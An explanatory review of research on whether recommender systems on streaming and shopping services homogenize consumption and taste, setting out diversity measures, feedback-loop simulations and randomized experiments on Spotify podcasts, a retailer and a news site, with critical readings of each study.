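# Whether recommender and streaming systems homogenize cultural taste, and what the evidence implies for generative AI

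## What it means for taste to become more alike, and how researchers measure it

Streaming services such as Spotify, YouTube and Netflix use recommender systems, software that selects and orders what each user sees or hears. Critics say that these systems homogenize cultural taste by drawing people who could choose among tens of millions of songs towards the same few, so that in time they come to like the same things. In 2020 and 2021, the UK House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee held an inquiry into the economics of music streaming. It reported that several submissions warned that algorithms might "reduce new music discovery, homogenise taste and disempower self-releasing artists". The government responded by commissioning a survey of existing research. *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production* (Hesmondhalgh,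 Campos Valverde and colleagues, 2023) points out that the MPs raised the worry about taste without expanding on it.

People who make the complaint mean different things by it. Soweto Kinch, a jazz saxophonist, told the committee in December 2020, according to the UK Parliament transcript, that independent artists now write for "a very narrow sonic wall" and that today's industry would never produce a Kate Bush or a David Bowie. His claim is about the music artists make, and it could be true even if no listener's habits had changed. Ormosi and Savani, writing to the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, argued that biases in recommenders can "homogenise taste and choices". Taste and choices are different, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the other.

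### How a recommender works

Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories consumed. If Ana and Ben have played the same thirty songs and Ben has also played another, the system infers that Ana may like that one too. Few listeners rate songs, so music services mostly infer preference from whether someone skips a track, lets it finish or adds it to a playlist. Content-based methods use audio analysis and information such as artist and title, while contextual methods use the time of day, the device or the weather. According to the UK government's *The impact of recommendation algorithms on the UK's music industry* (2023), services typically combine collaborative filtering with one of the other two.

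The system uses all this to score each song for each user, then shows the user the songs with the highest scores. The feedback loop that follows matters more for homogenization. Recommendations shape what people choose, and those choices become the data for the next recommendations. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop formally. In its model, a user picks from the recommended list with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses unaided. At the end of each month, the system retrains on everything people consumed, including what they consumed because the system recommended it.

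Popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour popular items, can arise from this loop even if nobody programs the system to promote hits. A song with a million plays shares listeners with almost every other song, so the system has grounds to recommend it to almost anybody. Most tracks on streaming services get few plays or none, so collaborative filtering has almost no data on them. A small lead can then grow. Suppose listeners like two songs equally, but one has 60 plays and the other has 40, and the system recommends the leader to everyone. If half of the next hundred plays follow the recommendation and the other half split evenly, the leader gets 75 of them, and its share of all plays rises from 60% to 67.5%. If the pattern continues, its share climbs towards 75%, although people choosing for themselves still divide equally between the two songs.

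Real services are often said to behave like this, but how far they do is uncertain. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues found that academic work on popularity bias relies heavily on simulations with a few public datasets and offers little evidence from working music services. Audio analysis takes no account of popularity, so a service that uses it can recommend tracks hardly anyone has played. UK streaming data showed a slight shift away from the most popular tracks and artists after 2018. It is also unclear how streaming compares with radio and the charts, which concentrated attention enormously between the 1950s and the 2000s. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues could find no systematic comparison of the two systems.

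A generative model learns statistical patterns from a large body of existing text, images or music and uses them to produce new items on request, whereas a recommender selects from existing ones. Developers commonly adjust the generative model afterwards by preference tuning. People compare outputs and choose the one they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score any output, and the developers train the generative model to produce outputs that score highly. Collaborative filtering and preference tuning both pool many people's choices, but collaborative filtering uses them to predict what one particular person would like, whereas a standard reward model applies one scale to everybody. The default output, which is what the model produces when a user specifies no preferences, therefore depends a good deal on what the raters as a group preferred.

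### Four places where variety can fall

Homogenization is a fall in variety, and one kind of variety can fall while another rises. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Collective diversity is how evenly the whole audience's consumption is spread across items, and its opposite is concentration. User similarity is the average overlap in consumption between pairs of people. Kinch was talking about the variety of works on offer, which involves producers as well as audiences. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues set out the parallel terms that media researchers use: exposure diversity for what individuals take in, aggregate diversity for the total across users or creators, content diversity for what is available, and source diversity for who makes it.

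*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), a study of podcast recommendations on Spotify, gives an example in which each user's consumption becomes more diverse while users become more alike. Four users each play one of four items, A, B, C and D, and no two play the same one. A recommender then shifts all four users to playing both A and B. Each user now plays two items instead of one, so individual diversity has risen. But the four users, who had nothing in common before, now play exactly the same items, and C and D have lost their whole audience.

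Here the play counts give some warning, since four items shrink to two, but in other cases they can miss the change. Suppose two users play only A and two play only B, and later all four split their plays equally between A and B. Each item has half of all plays both before and after the change. An analyst who had only each item's share of plays would find no change, even though all four users now play the same things.

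If the change runs in reverse, each user goes from two items to one, individual diversity falls, and the audience splits into separate groups. The totals again don't change. This is what people usually mean by "filter bubbles" or fragmentation, and Holtz and colleagues found roughly this pattern among podcast listeners. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) found the opposite in a simulation, with each user's consumption becoming more varied and users becoming more alike.

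There is a piece of algebra behind this. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, place every item on a line according to its genre, so that each user $j$ has a mean consumed genre $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ around it. They measure the difference between users by the variance of the means, and the variety within users by the average of the variances. If everyone consumes the same number of items, a standard identity links the two to the spread of all consumption taken together:

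$$\text{total variance} = \text{Var}(\mu_j) + \text{mean}(\sigma_j^2)$$

Suppose item A sits at 0 on a scale and item B at 10. If two users consume only A and two consume only B, their means are 0, 0, 10 and 10, so the variance between users is 25 and the variance within them is 0. If all four users consume A and B equally, every mean is 5, so the variance between users is 0 and the variance within them is 25. The total variance is 25 in both cases.

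Two papers could report this same change differently because definitions of "homogenization" vary. Aridor and colleagues use the word for growing likeness across users, and by that standard the four users have homogenized. Anwar and colleagues define homogeneity as one divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of their two quantities, so it is high only when people are alike and each of them also has narrow taste. Their formula gives a score of 1/25 both before and after the change.

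### Consumption and taste

All of this concerns what people play. Taste is what a person likes, or would choose unprompted, and a streaming log does not record it. The services' vocabulary blurs the difference. Musgrave, a researcher at the University of Westminster and Goldsmiths, notes that recommendations reportedly rest on "taste profiles" made from data collected on the platform. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) defines a user's taste profile as the average of the songs the user listened to in a given period. If the service queues a song and someone lets it run while washing up, the profile changes, whether or not the person liked the song.

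Consumption can converge while taste stays exactly where it was. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, user $j$ has a preferred genre $p_j$ that never changes, item $i$ has a quality $q_i$ and a genre $g_i$, and the user's benefit from the item is

$$U(j,i) = q_i - |p_j - g_i|$$

Suppose genres lie on a numerical scale, and a listener who prefers genre 8 can choose between a niche song at genre 8 with quality 100 and a hit at genre 0 with quality 110. The niche song is worth 100 to this listener, and the hit is worth 102, which is its quality minus its distance from the listener's preferred genre. A second listener, who prefers genre −8, has an equivalent niche song and values the two options the same way. Neither can judge quality well alone, but both infer from play counts that the hit is probably good, so they choose it. They now listen to the same song and are each slightly better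 off, but their tastes have not changed. Evidence that consumption is converging therefore does not by itself show that tastes are converging or that listeners are harmed.

Researchers get closer to measuring taste by separating organic listening, where users choose music through search or their library, from programmed listening, where the service picks the songs. According to figures that streaming companies gave the UK government, about 30% of listening is guided by the service and about 70% is led by the user. The government acknowledges in its report that this division is imperfect, because people may be returning to music that the service showed them earlier. In those cases, researchers can't tell from logs alone whether the recommender introduced listeners to a song they would always have enjoyed or whether hearing it repeatedly made them enjoy it.

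### The measures

Entropy, a measure from information theory, is the commonest way to put a number on individual diversity. If a share $s_c$ of a person's plays goes to category $c$, the Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

Entropy is 0 for someone who plays a single category. A person who divides their time equally between news and comedy scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and one who spends 90% on news and 10% on comedy scores 0.33. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.4 for the 90/10 split. The score depends on what counts as a category. Someone who plays ten true-crime podcasts equally has an entropy of 2.30 if each show is a category and 0 if each genre is.

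The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, measures inequality. For $d$ items with play counts $w_1$ to $w_d$ and average count $\bar{w}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |w_i - w_j|}{2 d^2 \bar{w}}$$

Two songs with 9 plays and 1 play have a Gini of 16/40, or 0.4, and two songs with 5 plays each have a Gini of 0. Barlacchi and colleagues apply the formula both to the whole audience and to single users, and read a higher value as less diversity. For single users, they count only the items that a person has already played. Someone who only ever plays one song therefore scores 0, the same as someone who plays a thousand songs once each, because the coefficient measures how evenly plays are spread, not how many songs they cover. For the whole audience, they count the full catalogue, so the Gini can rise even when no one has changed their listening. If four songs have equal audiences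 and the service adds four that nobody plays, it jumps from 0 to 0.5.

Economists and competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares:

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares of all items, which equals the chance that two plays drawn at random are of the same item. Two equal shares give 0.5, and shares of 90% and 10% give 0.82. Because squaring makes small shares count for very little, the index tracks superstars, the most popular items, far better than the long tail of items with small audiences. For example, if one song has half of all plays and fifty others have 1% each, the index is 0.255. If five songs with 10% each replace those fifty, the index rises only to 0.30, while entropy drops from 2.65 to 1.50. Two studies of the same market could therefore disagree about how much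 it had changed because they used different formulas.

None of these three, applied to totals, gives any information about who plays what. For that, researchers compare people in pairs. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of items that two people share by the number that either has played:

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|I_u \cap I_v|}{|I_u \cup I_v|}$$

If one person has played A, B and C and another has played B, C and D, they share two of four items, so their overlap is 0.5. User similarity is the average overlap across all pairs of users. The table shows the measures for the four users, assuming that the catalogue has four songs and that each user plays each of their songs equally often.

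| Who plays what | Entropy of each user | Gini, whole audience | HHI, whole audience | Average Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (A), (A), (B), (B) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| (AB) four times | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (A) four times | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| (ABCD) four times | 1.39 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Consumption is spread perfectly evenly over items in both the top and bottom rows, even though users share no items in one row and all of them in the other. Jaccard overlap has weaknesses too. A song played once counts as much as a song played five hundred times, and the overlap between any two people tends to be small in a very large catalogue, which makes values from different services hard to compare.

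Every measure so far also treats any two items as equally different. Anderson and colleagues illustrate the trouble with two listeners, one who divides their time equally between two Beatles songs and another who divides it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Entropy over songs is 0.69 for both. Their remedy is the generalist-specialist score, which needs a map of music. Spotify makes one by running word2vec, an algorithm designed for language, on more than 850 million playlists, treating each playlist as a document and each song as a word. Every song becomes a vector with 40 coordinates, and songs that often appear in playlists together end up close together. The score then takes the average $\vec{\mu}$ of a user's song vectors $\vec{s}_j$, weighted by the number of plays $w_j$, and asks how closely the songs point in the direction of that average:

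$$GS = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j} \sum_j w_j \cos(\vec{s}_j, \vec{\mu})$$

A high score means the listener is a specialist with narrow taste, and a low score means the listener is a generalist. Suppose all the vectors have the same length, the two Beatles songs lie 20 degrees apart, and the funk and the chant lie at right angles. Each pair's average falls midway between its two songs, so the Beatles listener scores the cosine of 10 degrees, or 0.98, and the other listener scores the cosine of 45 degrees, or 0.71.

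The drawback is that these distances depend on listeners' habits. Two songs are close when people put them in the same playlists, regardless of how they sound. If a recommender led many people to put funk and chant in the same playlists, the two would move closer together on the map, and a person who listened to both would appear to have narrower taste even if their listening had not changed. Spotify retrains its map daily, so Anderson and colleagues measured every listener against the map from a single day, 28 July 2019.

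## Models and simulations of the recommendation feedback loop

Researchers usually study the feedback loop by simulating it, because few people outside the companies can see a working service's data and nobody can rerun a service's history without its recommender. In each round of a simulation, each simulated user picks an item, either from the recommender's list or unaided, by a rule the researchers wrote. The program adds these picks to the record of past choices, retrains the recommender on that record, and generates new lists for the next round. After many rounds, the researchers calculate diversity and similarity from the choices or the lists. They can then start again from the same point with a different recommender, or with none, and attribute any difference in the outcome to that change.

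### How personal variety can rise while sales concentrate

In the mid-2000s, many people expected recommenders to spread demand more widely. The writer Chris Anderson argued in 2006 that their main effect was to help people move from hits to niches. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) showed how recommenders could instead concentrate demand on hits.

Their simplest model has two products, white and black. A customer left alone buys white with probability $p$. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer follows the suggestion with probability $r$. When white is ahead, the chance that the next customer buys it is therefore

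$$p(1-r) + r$$

and when black is ahead, the chance is only $p(1-r)$. White's share of sales eventually settles at one of these two values. With $p$ and $r$ both at 0.5, as in the earlier example of two equally liked songs, the leader ends up with 75%.

Suppose instead that customers lean towards white, with $p$ at 0.7 and $r$ still at 0.5. In 73% of cases, white ends with 85% of sales. In the other 27%, black gets ahead early and stays there, ending with 65% of sales, although customers would choose it only 30% of the time without recommendations. A 65–35 split is slightly more even than the original 70–30, so recommendations can occasionally reduce concentration. On average they increase it, both here and for most other values of $p$ and $r$.

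With only two products, the model can't show much about the variety in one person's purchases. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore also simulated 50 consumers and 50 products, placed as points on a map. Consumers prefer products close to them, but at first they know only some of the products, mostly mainstream ones in the middle of the map and a few near themselves. A recommendation makes the consumer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. The consumers shopped for 200 rounds without recommendations and then 200 with them. The results are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

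Fleder and Hosanagar compared two collaborative filters. The standard one finds the customers most similar to the user and recommends the product they have bought most. The other divides each product's purchases within that group by its total sales, to avoid repeatedly recommending products everyone already knows. People in the industry had told Fleder and Hosanagar that this adjustment was common.

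| | No recommendations | Standard filter | Filter that discounts hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini, all sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each consumer knows of | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each consumer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Both filters introduced consumers to new products and concentrated sales. But with the standard filter, each consumer bought a narrower range than before. Only the filter that discounts hits produced what researchers now call the diversity paradox, in which individual diversity rises while collective diversity falls. This happens because the products people discover are new to them but already familiar to others. With that filter, the rise in concentration was small, and sales became less concentrated in 17% of the runs.

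### Training on choices that the system influenced

Each time a recommender is retrained, the plays it prompted count as evidence of what people like. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) named this problem algorithmic confounding and simulated its consequences in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

Their simulation has 100 users with fixed preferences, and ten new items appear each round. Each user takes one item per round, never the same one twice. The choice depends on how much the user expects to benefit from the item and on its place in the list. An item in second place gets 57% of the weight it would have at the top, and an item in tenth place gets 16%. Users can judge the benefit almost perfectly in advance, so any worse choice comes mainly from the order of the list.

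People with similar tastes should end up with some of the same items, so an increase in overlap isn't necessarily a fault. To account for this, Chaney and colleagues included an ideal recommender that ranks items by their true benefit to each user. They paired each user with the user the system rated most similar, calculated the Jaccard overlap between the two users' items, and counted only the overlap beyond the ideal recommender's as homogenization.

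They then tested four realistic recommenders, based on popularity, item descriptions, friends' choices and matrix factorization. Matrix factorization is a form of collaborative filtering that summarizes each user and item as a short list of numbers. When they trained these systems only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender and then returned to its level. When they retrained the systems every round, the users' similarity rose steadily above that level, without benefiting them. The users who did worst were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Matrix factorization and item descriptions made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorization concentrated consumption on fewer items.

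The comparison between single and repeated training doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the starting data and the length of the run also differed. With single training, the systems learned from 50 rounds in which users saw only new items in random order, and users then followed recommendations for 50 rounds. With repeated training, the systems started from only ten such random rounds, and users then followed recommendations for 90. Some of the extra similarity under repeated training could come from the smaller amount of starting data or the longer run.

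### A simulation built on real purchases and listening

The users in both of these studies are invented. Barlacchi and colleagues instead started from the real histories of 1,021 Amazon customers (2018 to 2020) and 366 users of Last.fm, a site that logs what people listen to (2006 to 2008). The Amazon data contain 1,448 items, which appear to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than individual products. The Last.fm data contain 9,254 artists.

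Barlacchi and colleagues trained and tuned eight recommenders on the first six months of data and simulated the next 24 months. Each day, a simulated user picks as many items as the real user did on that date. The user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Otherwise, the user picks from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own most frequent past choices and 20% are unfamiliar items drawn at random. The program updates this set at each monthly retraining.

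On Amazon, purchases usually became more concentrated when users followed recommendations more often. SpectralCF, a collaborative filter that uses patterns in the whole network of links between users and items, produced the largest change. After 24 months, the collective Gini was 0.71 if nobody followed its recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. The average overlap between users more than doubled under SpectralCF and two other systems, BPR and DCN-V2. In one illustration, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86% less.

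In Barlacchi and colleagues' tests before the simulation, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the Amazon items, or about 25 of them, so at full adoption everyone would start by choosing from much the same short list. DCN-V2 recommended 4% of the items and BPR 7%, while the other five systems each recommended about 39% or more. The three systems that recommended the fewest items before the simulation were also the three that concentrated purchases most sharply during it. Much of the rise in the Gini may therefore reflect how narrow their recommendations were to begin with, rather than an effect that built up as the loop ran.

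The effects on Last.fm were much milder. The collective Gini changed little with adoption, and overlap between users rose by about 15% at most, a change so small that two of the paper's analyses show it going in opposite directions. In all eight systems, individual diversity at the end of the run was much higher when users followed recommendations more often. Some of that gain was not discovery: under SpectralCF, people mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew. ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, produced the largest gains and also raised collective diversity. These results are more relevant to music than the Amazon ones, but they come from a few hundred people whose listening predates the spread of streaming.

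### Why individual diversity falls even without recommendations

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, an earlier simulation of Amazon customers, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) also compared results at different adoption rates at the end of the run. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, the average individual Gini fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender, and they concluded that the loop makes each person's purchases more diverse. They noted that this agreed with a field experiment at an online retailer, although Holtz and colleagues had found the reverse among podcast listeners on Spotify. Similarity between users more than doubled under a recommender called LightGCN but fell by up to a third under NeuMF, the most accurate of those tested.

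In the 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each run month by month. The average individual Gini rose throughout the 24 months on both datasets and at every adoption rate, so individual diversity kept falling. They therefore now call the earlier gain "illusory" and conclude that the feedback loop narrows what each person consumes.

But individual diversity also falls when the adoption rate is 0, meaning no one follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't be causing that decline. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the diversity curves as similar in shape across adoption rates, with higher adoption starting from greater diversity. If so, the recommender contributes little or nothing to the decline. On Last.fm, simulated users who follow recommendations still have more diverse listening after two years than those who never do, so the gain in diversity does not seem illusory.

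One possible cause of the decline is the rule for autonomous choices. It gives item $i$ the following value for user $u$:

$$V_{u,i} = c_u + G_u \log(1+s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{1+s_i} + \xi_{u,i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the item's popularity with all users, $G_u$ is the user's own Gini, the term with $\lambda$ is a bonus for rare items, and $\xi_{u,i}$ is random noise. The first term, $c_u$, is the user's average number of interactions, which is the same for every item and so doesn't affect which one the user picks. The formula has no term for how much a particular user likes a particular item. Personal taste enters only through the 40% of candidates drawn from the user's own past choices.

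The formula also contains a feedback loop that does not depend on a recommender. The higher a user's Gini, the more weight popularity carries in the next choice. In a simple version without the bonus and the noise, an item ten times as popular as another is about twice as likely to be picked by a user with a Gini of 0.3, and about four times as likely if the Gini is 0.6. As a user's choices become more uneven, the user is drawn more strongly to hits, which can make the choices more uneven still.

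This can't be the whole explanation, because at an adoption rate of 1 users make no autonomous choices and their diversity still falls. In all the runs, Barlacchi and colleagues measure diversity by calculating each user's Gini over the user's entire history up to that point, and this figure can rise even if a person's habits never change. For example, a listener might alternate between one favourite artist and artists they have never played before. After two plays, each artist has one play and the Gini is 0. After 20 plays, the favourite has ten and ten other artists have one each, which gives a Gini of 0.41. After 200 plays it is 0.49. The rise is fast at first and then levels off, as it does in the Last.fm simulation.

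The published results don't show how much the choice rule, the measure and, at high adoption rates, the recommender each contribute to the decline. Calculating the Gini separately for each month would remove the effect of accumulation. A second check would be to compare the simulated users with the real ones, whose purchases and plays over the same two years are in the data. Barlacchi and colleagues used those records to set how many items each simulated user picked each day, but they don't report whether real users' diversity also fell.

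### Recommenders that generate item codes

The simulations above all use recommenders that score existing items and list the highest-scoring ones. A newer kind, the generative recommender, gives each item a short code that runs from broad to specific, like a library shelf mark. It then picks the next item to recommend by generating that item's code one symbol at a time, much as a language model generates text. It still recommends only existing items.

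Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two sequential ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which use the order of a person's past choices to score every item as a possible next choice. They simulated 4,905 Amazon customers buying office products and 19,412 buying toys. Each customer was a language model, Qwen3-8B, with a profile based on a real person's purchases and reviews. In each of 15 cycles, the customer saw five products and had to choose one, and the recommender then retrained on the choices. The table shows the results after the last cycle. Overlap measures how much different customers' lists had in common, and the Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the lists were spread over the catalogue.

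| Recommender | Type | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Sequential | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Sequential | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing and homogenization. Their results for office products support this, but their results for toys are mixed. On toys, OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four systems, while TIGER had the lowest overlap but the most concentrated recommendations. The Gini coefficient rose over the 15 cycles for all four systems on both datasets.

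Yang and colleagues also measured how varied each customer's list was, using the entropy of its product categories. Entropy fell in most cases, and it fell fastest at first for the two sequential systems. The main exception was OneRec on toys, where entropy over the finest categories ran at about one and a half times its starting level. A list of five products can't have an entropy above $\ln 5$, or 1.61, so OneRec, which peaked at 1.57 times its starting level, must have begun at no more than 64% of the maximum. Each system is plotted relative to its own starting point, so one that starts with narrow lists has more room to rise.

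Variety can also shrink inside a generative recommender before its recommendation lists become less varied. In the office products simulation, the ten most common first symbols in TIGER's product codes accounted for 27% of its recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. TIGER came to recommend from fewer broad groups of products, although it still varied its choices within them.

Using language models as customers adds further uncertainty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the simulated customers against real behaviour and ran each set-up only once. All the customers are the same language model with different profiles, so they may be more alike than real people, and the recommender would then learn from that similarity. The simulated customers also can't search for something else, ignore the list or leave. Yang and colleagues didn't run the simulation without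 a recommender, so the experiment can compare the four systems but can't show whether any of them made customers more alike than they would have been on their own.

### What a simulation can establish

Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. They write that simulations let researchers repeat a run under identical conditions and see the effect of changing a parameter, but that they also rest on heavy assumptions, don't necessarily reflect the real world and are poor at revealing unexpected effects.

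In simulations, Fleder and Hosanagar showed that a recommender can concentrate sales even if it is designed to play down hits, and even while individual people keep discovering new products. So listeners' sense that they are discovering more music is not good evidence that listening across the whole audience is becoming more diverse.

These simulations don't establish whether real services behave this way, and even the direction of the effect can depend on the assumptions. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave their simulated consumers a strong dislike of repeating purchases, the filter that discounts hits lowered the Gini by 0.03 instead of raising it by 0.02. The effect also depends on what the recommender replaces. A list of the five best-selling products produced a Gini of 0.85, higher than either filter did. A recommender could therefore make consumption more concentrated than it would be with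 no guidance, but less concentrated than it would be with bestseller charts. Researchers have to learn from real audiences how much people want variety and what guided their choices before.

The size of a simulated effect is even harder to apply to real services. The Gini of 0.95 for SpectralCF depends on people always following recommendations, whereas streaming companies report that users direct most of their own listening.

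These simulations also provide little evidence about taste. Fleder and Hosanagar, like Chaney and colleagues, fix each user's preferences at the start, so only consumption can converge. Other researchers have modeled repeated exposure as changing preferences, but they have to assume how it does so. Yang and colleagues let their simulated customers revise their profiles every five cycles. A language model produces these revisions by summarizing its own earlier choices, and nobody has shown that people's tastes change in the same way.

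## Randomized experiments on what people consume

In a randomized experiment, a service randomly assigns some users to one version of its recommender and others to a different version or none. The groups start out alike on average, so if they go on to consume different things, the recommender is the likely cause. Because real people make the choices, researchers don't have to invent a rule for how people choose, as they do in a simulation. But an experiment only measures a recommender's effect relative to a baseline, which is whatever the other group gets. It might show that a recommender concentrates listening less than a list of hits does, but not whether it concentrates listening more than no recommendations at all. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments may come from differences in their baselines.

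### Recommendations against none

The experiment closest to Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed 1,138,238 visitors, who viewed 82,290 products. About three quarters of the visitors saw no recommendations. The rest saw one of two kinds of panel, showing products that other customers had either viewed or bought along with the one on the page. Both used ordinary collaborative filtering, and every three days the system updated its record of which products customers viewed or bought together.

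Visitors who saw either panel spread their views and purchases less evenly across products than visitors who saw no recommendations, and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. A smaller group of shoppers leaves more products unsold, which by itself raises the Gini coefficient, so Lee and Hosanagar compared each panel's group with random samples from the larger group that saw no recommendations.

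Niche products sold more with recommendations, but popular products gained more. If a hit goes from 100 sales to 130 and a niche product goes from 10 to 11, the niche producer is better off, although its share of the two products' sales drops from 9.1% to 7.8%. Lee and Hosanagar also looked at which products people bought together, and found that recommendations led shoppers to explore new kinds of products, but led similar shoppers to the same ones. This is the mechanism Fleder and Hosanagar had proposed.

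Lee and Hosanagar found no significant change in the variety of each person's purchases, but a change would have been very hard to detect in their data. Only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most bought a single item. Each shopper's Gini coefficient also covered every product category on the site, including those where the shopper bought nothing, so the average was about 0.998 with or without recommendations. The study is therefore weak evidence either way, though Holtz and colleagues describe the effect on individual diversity as "neutral-to-positive".

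### Personalized picks against a shared list

In April 2019, Spotify wanted more of its music listeners to try podcasts. Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, they all saw ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For 405,401 users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music history and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of the same gender, age group and country.

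About 6.5% of users with the personalized shelf streamed a podcast, compared with 4.8% of those who saw popular picks, and the personalized group had 28.90% more streams per user. Its streams were also spread more evenly over podcasts, with a Gini coefficient across the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts of 0.642, compared with 0.692 for the group that saw popular picks. Holtz and colleagues also measured how much listeners differed from one another by comparing each listener's mix of 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, with the average mix. This measure of diversity across users was 5.96% higher in the personalized group.

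Individual diversity moved the other way. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy over the categories was 11.51% lower with personalized picks. This figure is the basis for the claim that personalization narrows what each person hears, but it isn't a clean estimate of cause and effect. People were randomly assigned to a shelf, but the shelf influenced who listened, and the figure compares only listeners.

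For every 1,000 users in each group, 48 stream a podcast with popular picks and 65 do with personalized picks. Listeners' average entropy is 0.620 with popular picks and 0.549 with personalized picks. If 48 of the 65 would have listened anyway, and their listening stayed just as varied, an average entropy of 0.35 among the 17 extra listeners would bring the overall average down to 0.549. The entire drop would then come from new listeners with narrow habits, without anyone's listening becoming narrower.

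Researchers can avoid this problem by including everyone and assigning an entropy of 0 to people who streamed nothing. Average entropy is then 21.16% higher with personalized picks, mainly because more people listened to something. That comparison is properly randomized, but it doesn't show whether existing listeners narrowed their choices.

Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast whichever shelf they saw, and found a fall of 11.29%. These people can't be observed directly, so the researchers inferred who they were from age, gender and how long each user had had an account. They assumed that, among users who match on these details and see the same shelf, the variety of a person's listening doesn't depend on whether they needed the personalized shelf to stream a podcast. In the example above, a difference of this kind would make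 the result misleading. Age, gender and account age also explain less than 1% of the variation in who streamed, so adjusting for them was unlikely to move the estimate far from 11.51%.

The category tags also make the drop in diversity hard to interpret. People who listened averaged only about one and a half streams each, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among the podcast's category tags. One stream of a podcast with four tags has an entropy of 1.39, while one stream of a podcast with a single tag has an entropy of 0. The personalized group may have chosen podcasts with fewer tags, and Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop this explains. Fewer tags could mean narrower content, or only that the podcast's makers filled in the form differently.

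A longer experiment, reported in *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021), also found that personalization reduced the diversity of the news each person read. It ran for more than 20 weeks at a major German news outlet. Some readers saw the homepage in the order an editor had chosen, which was the same for everyone at any given moment. Others saw the same first three articles, but an algorithm filled the fourth place with the remaining article it predicted they were most likely to click.

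Clicks on that fourth place rose by about 4% on average. The gain was 18.5% for people with 50 visits, but for people with little reading history, the algorithm's choices drew fewer clicks than the editor's. The algorithm also did worse on days with surprising news. Readers who saw its choices spread their clicks less evenly over news categories. The algorithm combined each reader's own history with what other readers were currently clicking on. Claussen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to the reader's own history, and other readers' clicks had little effect on it.

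### Whether the effects last

Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until 17 July 2019, about eleven weeks after the experiment ended. The differences between the groups in how much people streamed, how varied their listening was and how much listeners differed from one another all shrank quickly, and some disappeared. If two weeks of personalized podcast recommendations had changed what people like, those differences should have persisted.

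The later part of that period is hard to interpret because Spotify gave the personalized shelf to all users in late May, including those who had previously seen popular picks. The gap could have closed because the shelf then changed those users' listening too. The results for 3 to 17 May are more informative, because Spotify had temporarily removed the shelf for everyone. The treatment was also slight. The shelf disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, so for many people it influenced little more than their first choice.

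During the experiment, the personalized shelf also affected what people streamed from other parts of the app, such as search and their library. Streams from these parts rose by 10.47%, compared with 55.75% on the home page. Among people who used these parts, entropy was 3.31% lower than in the group with popular picks. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have changed what people looked for on their own. But a person who found a podcast on the shelf and later played another episode from their library would produce the same pattern without any change in taste.

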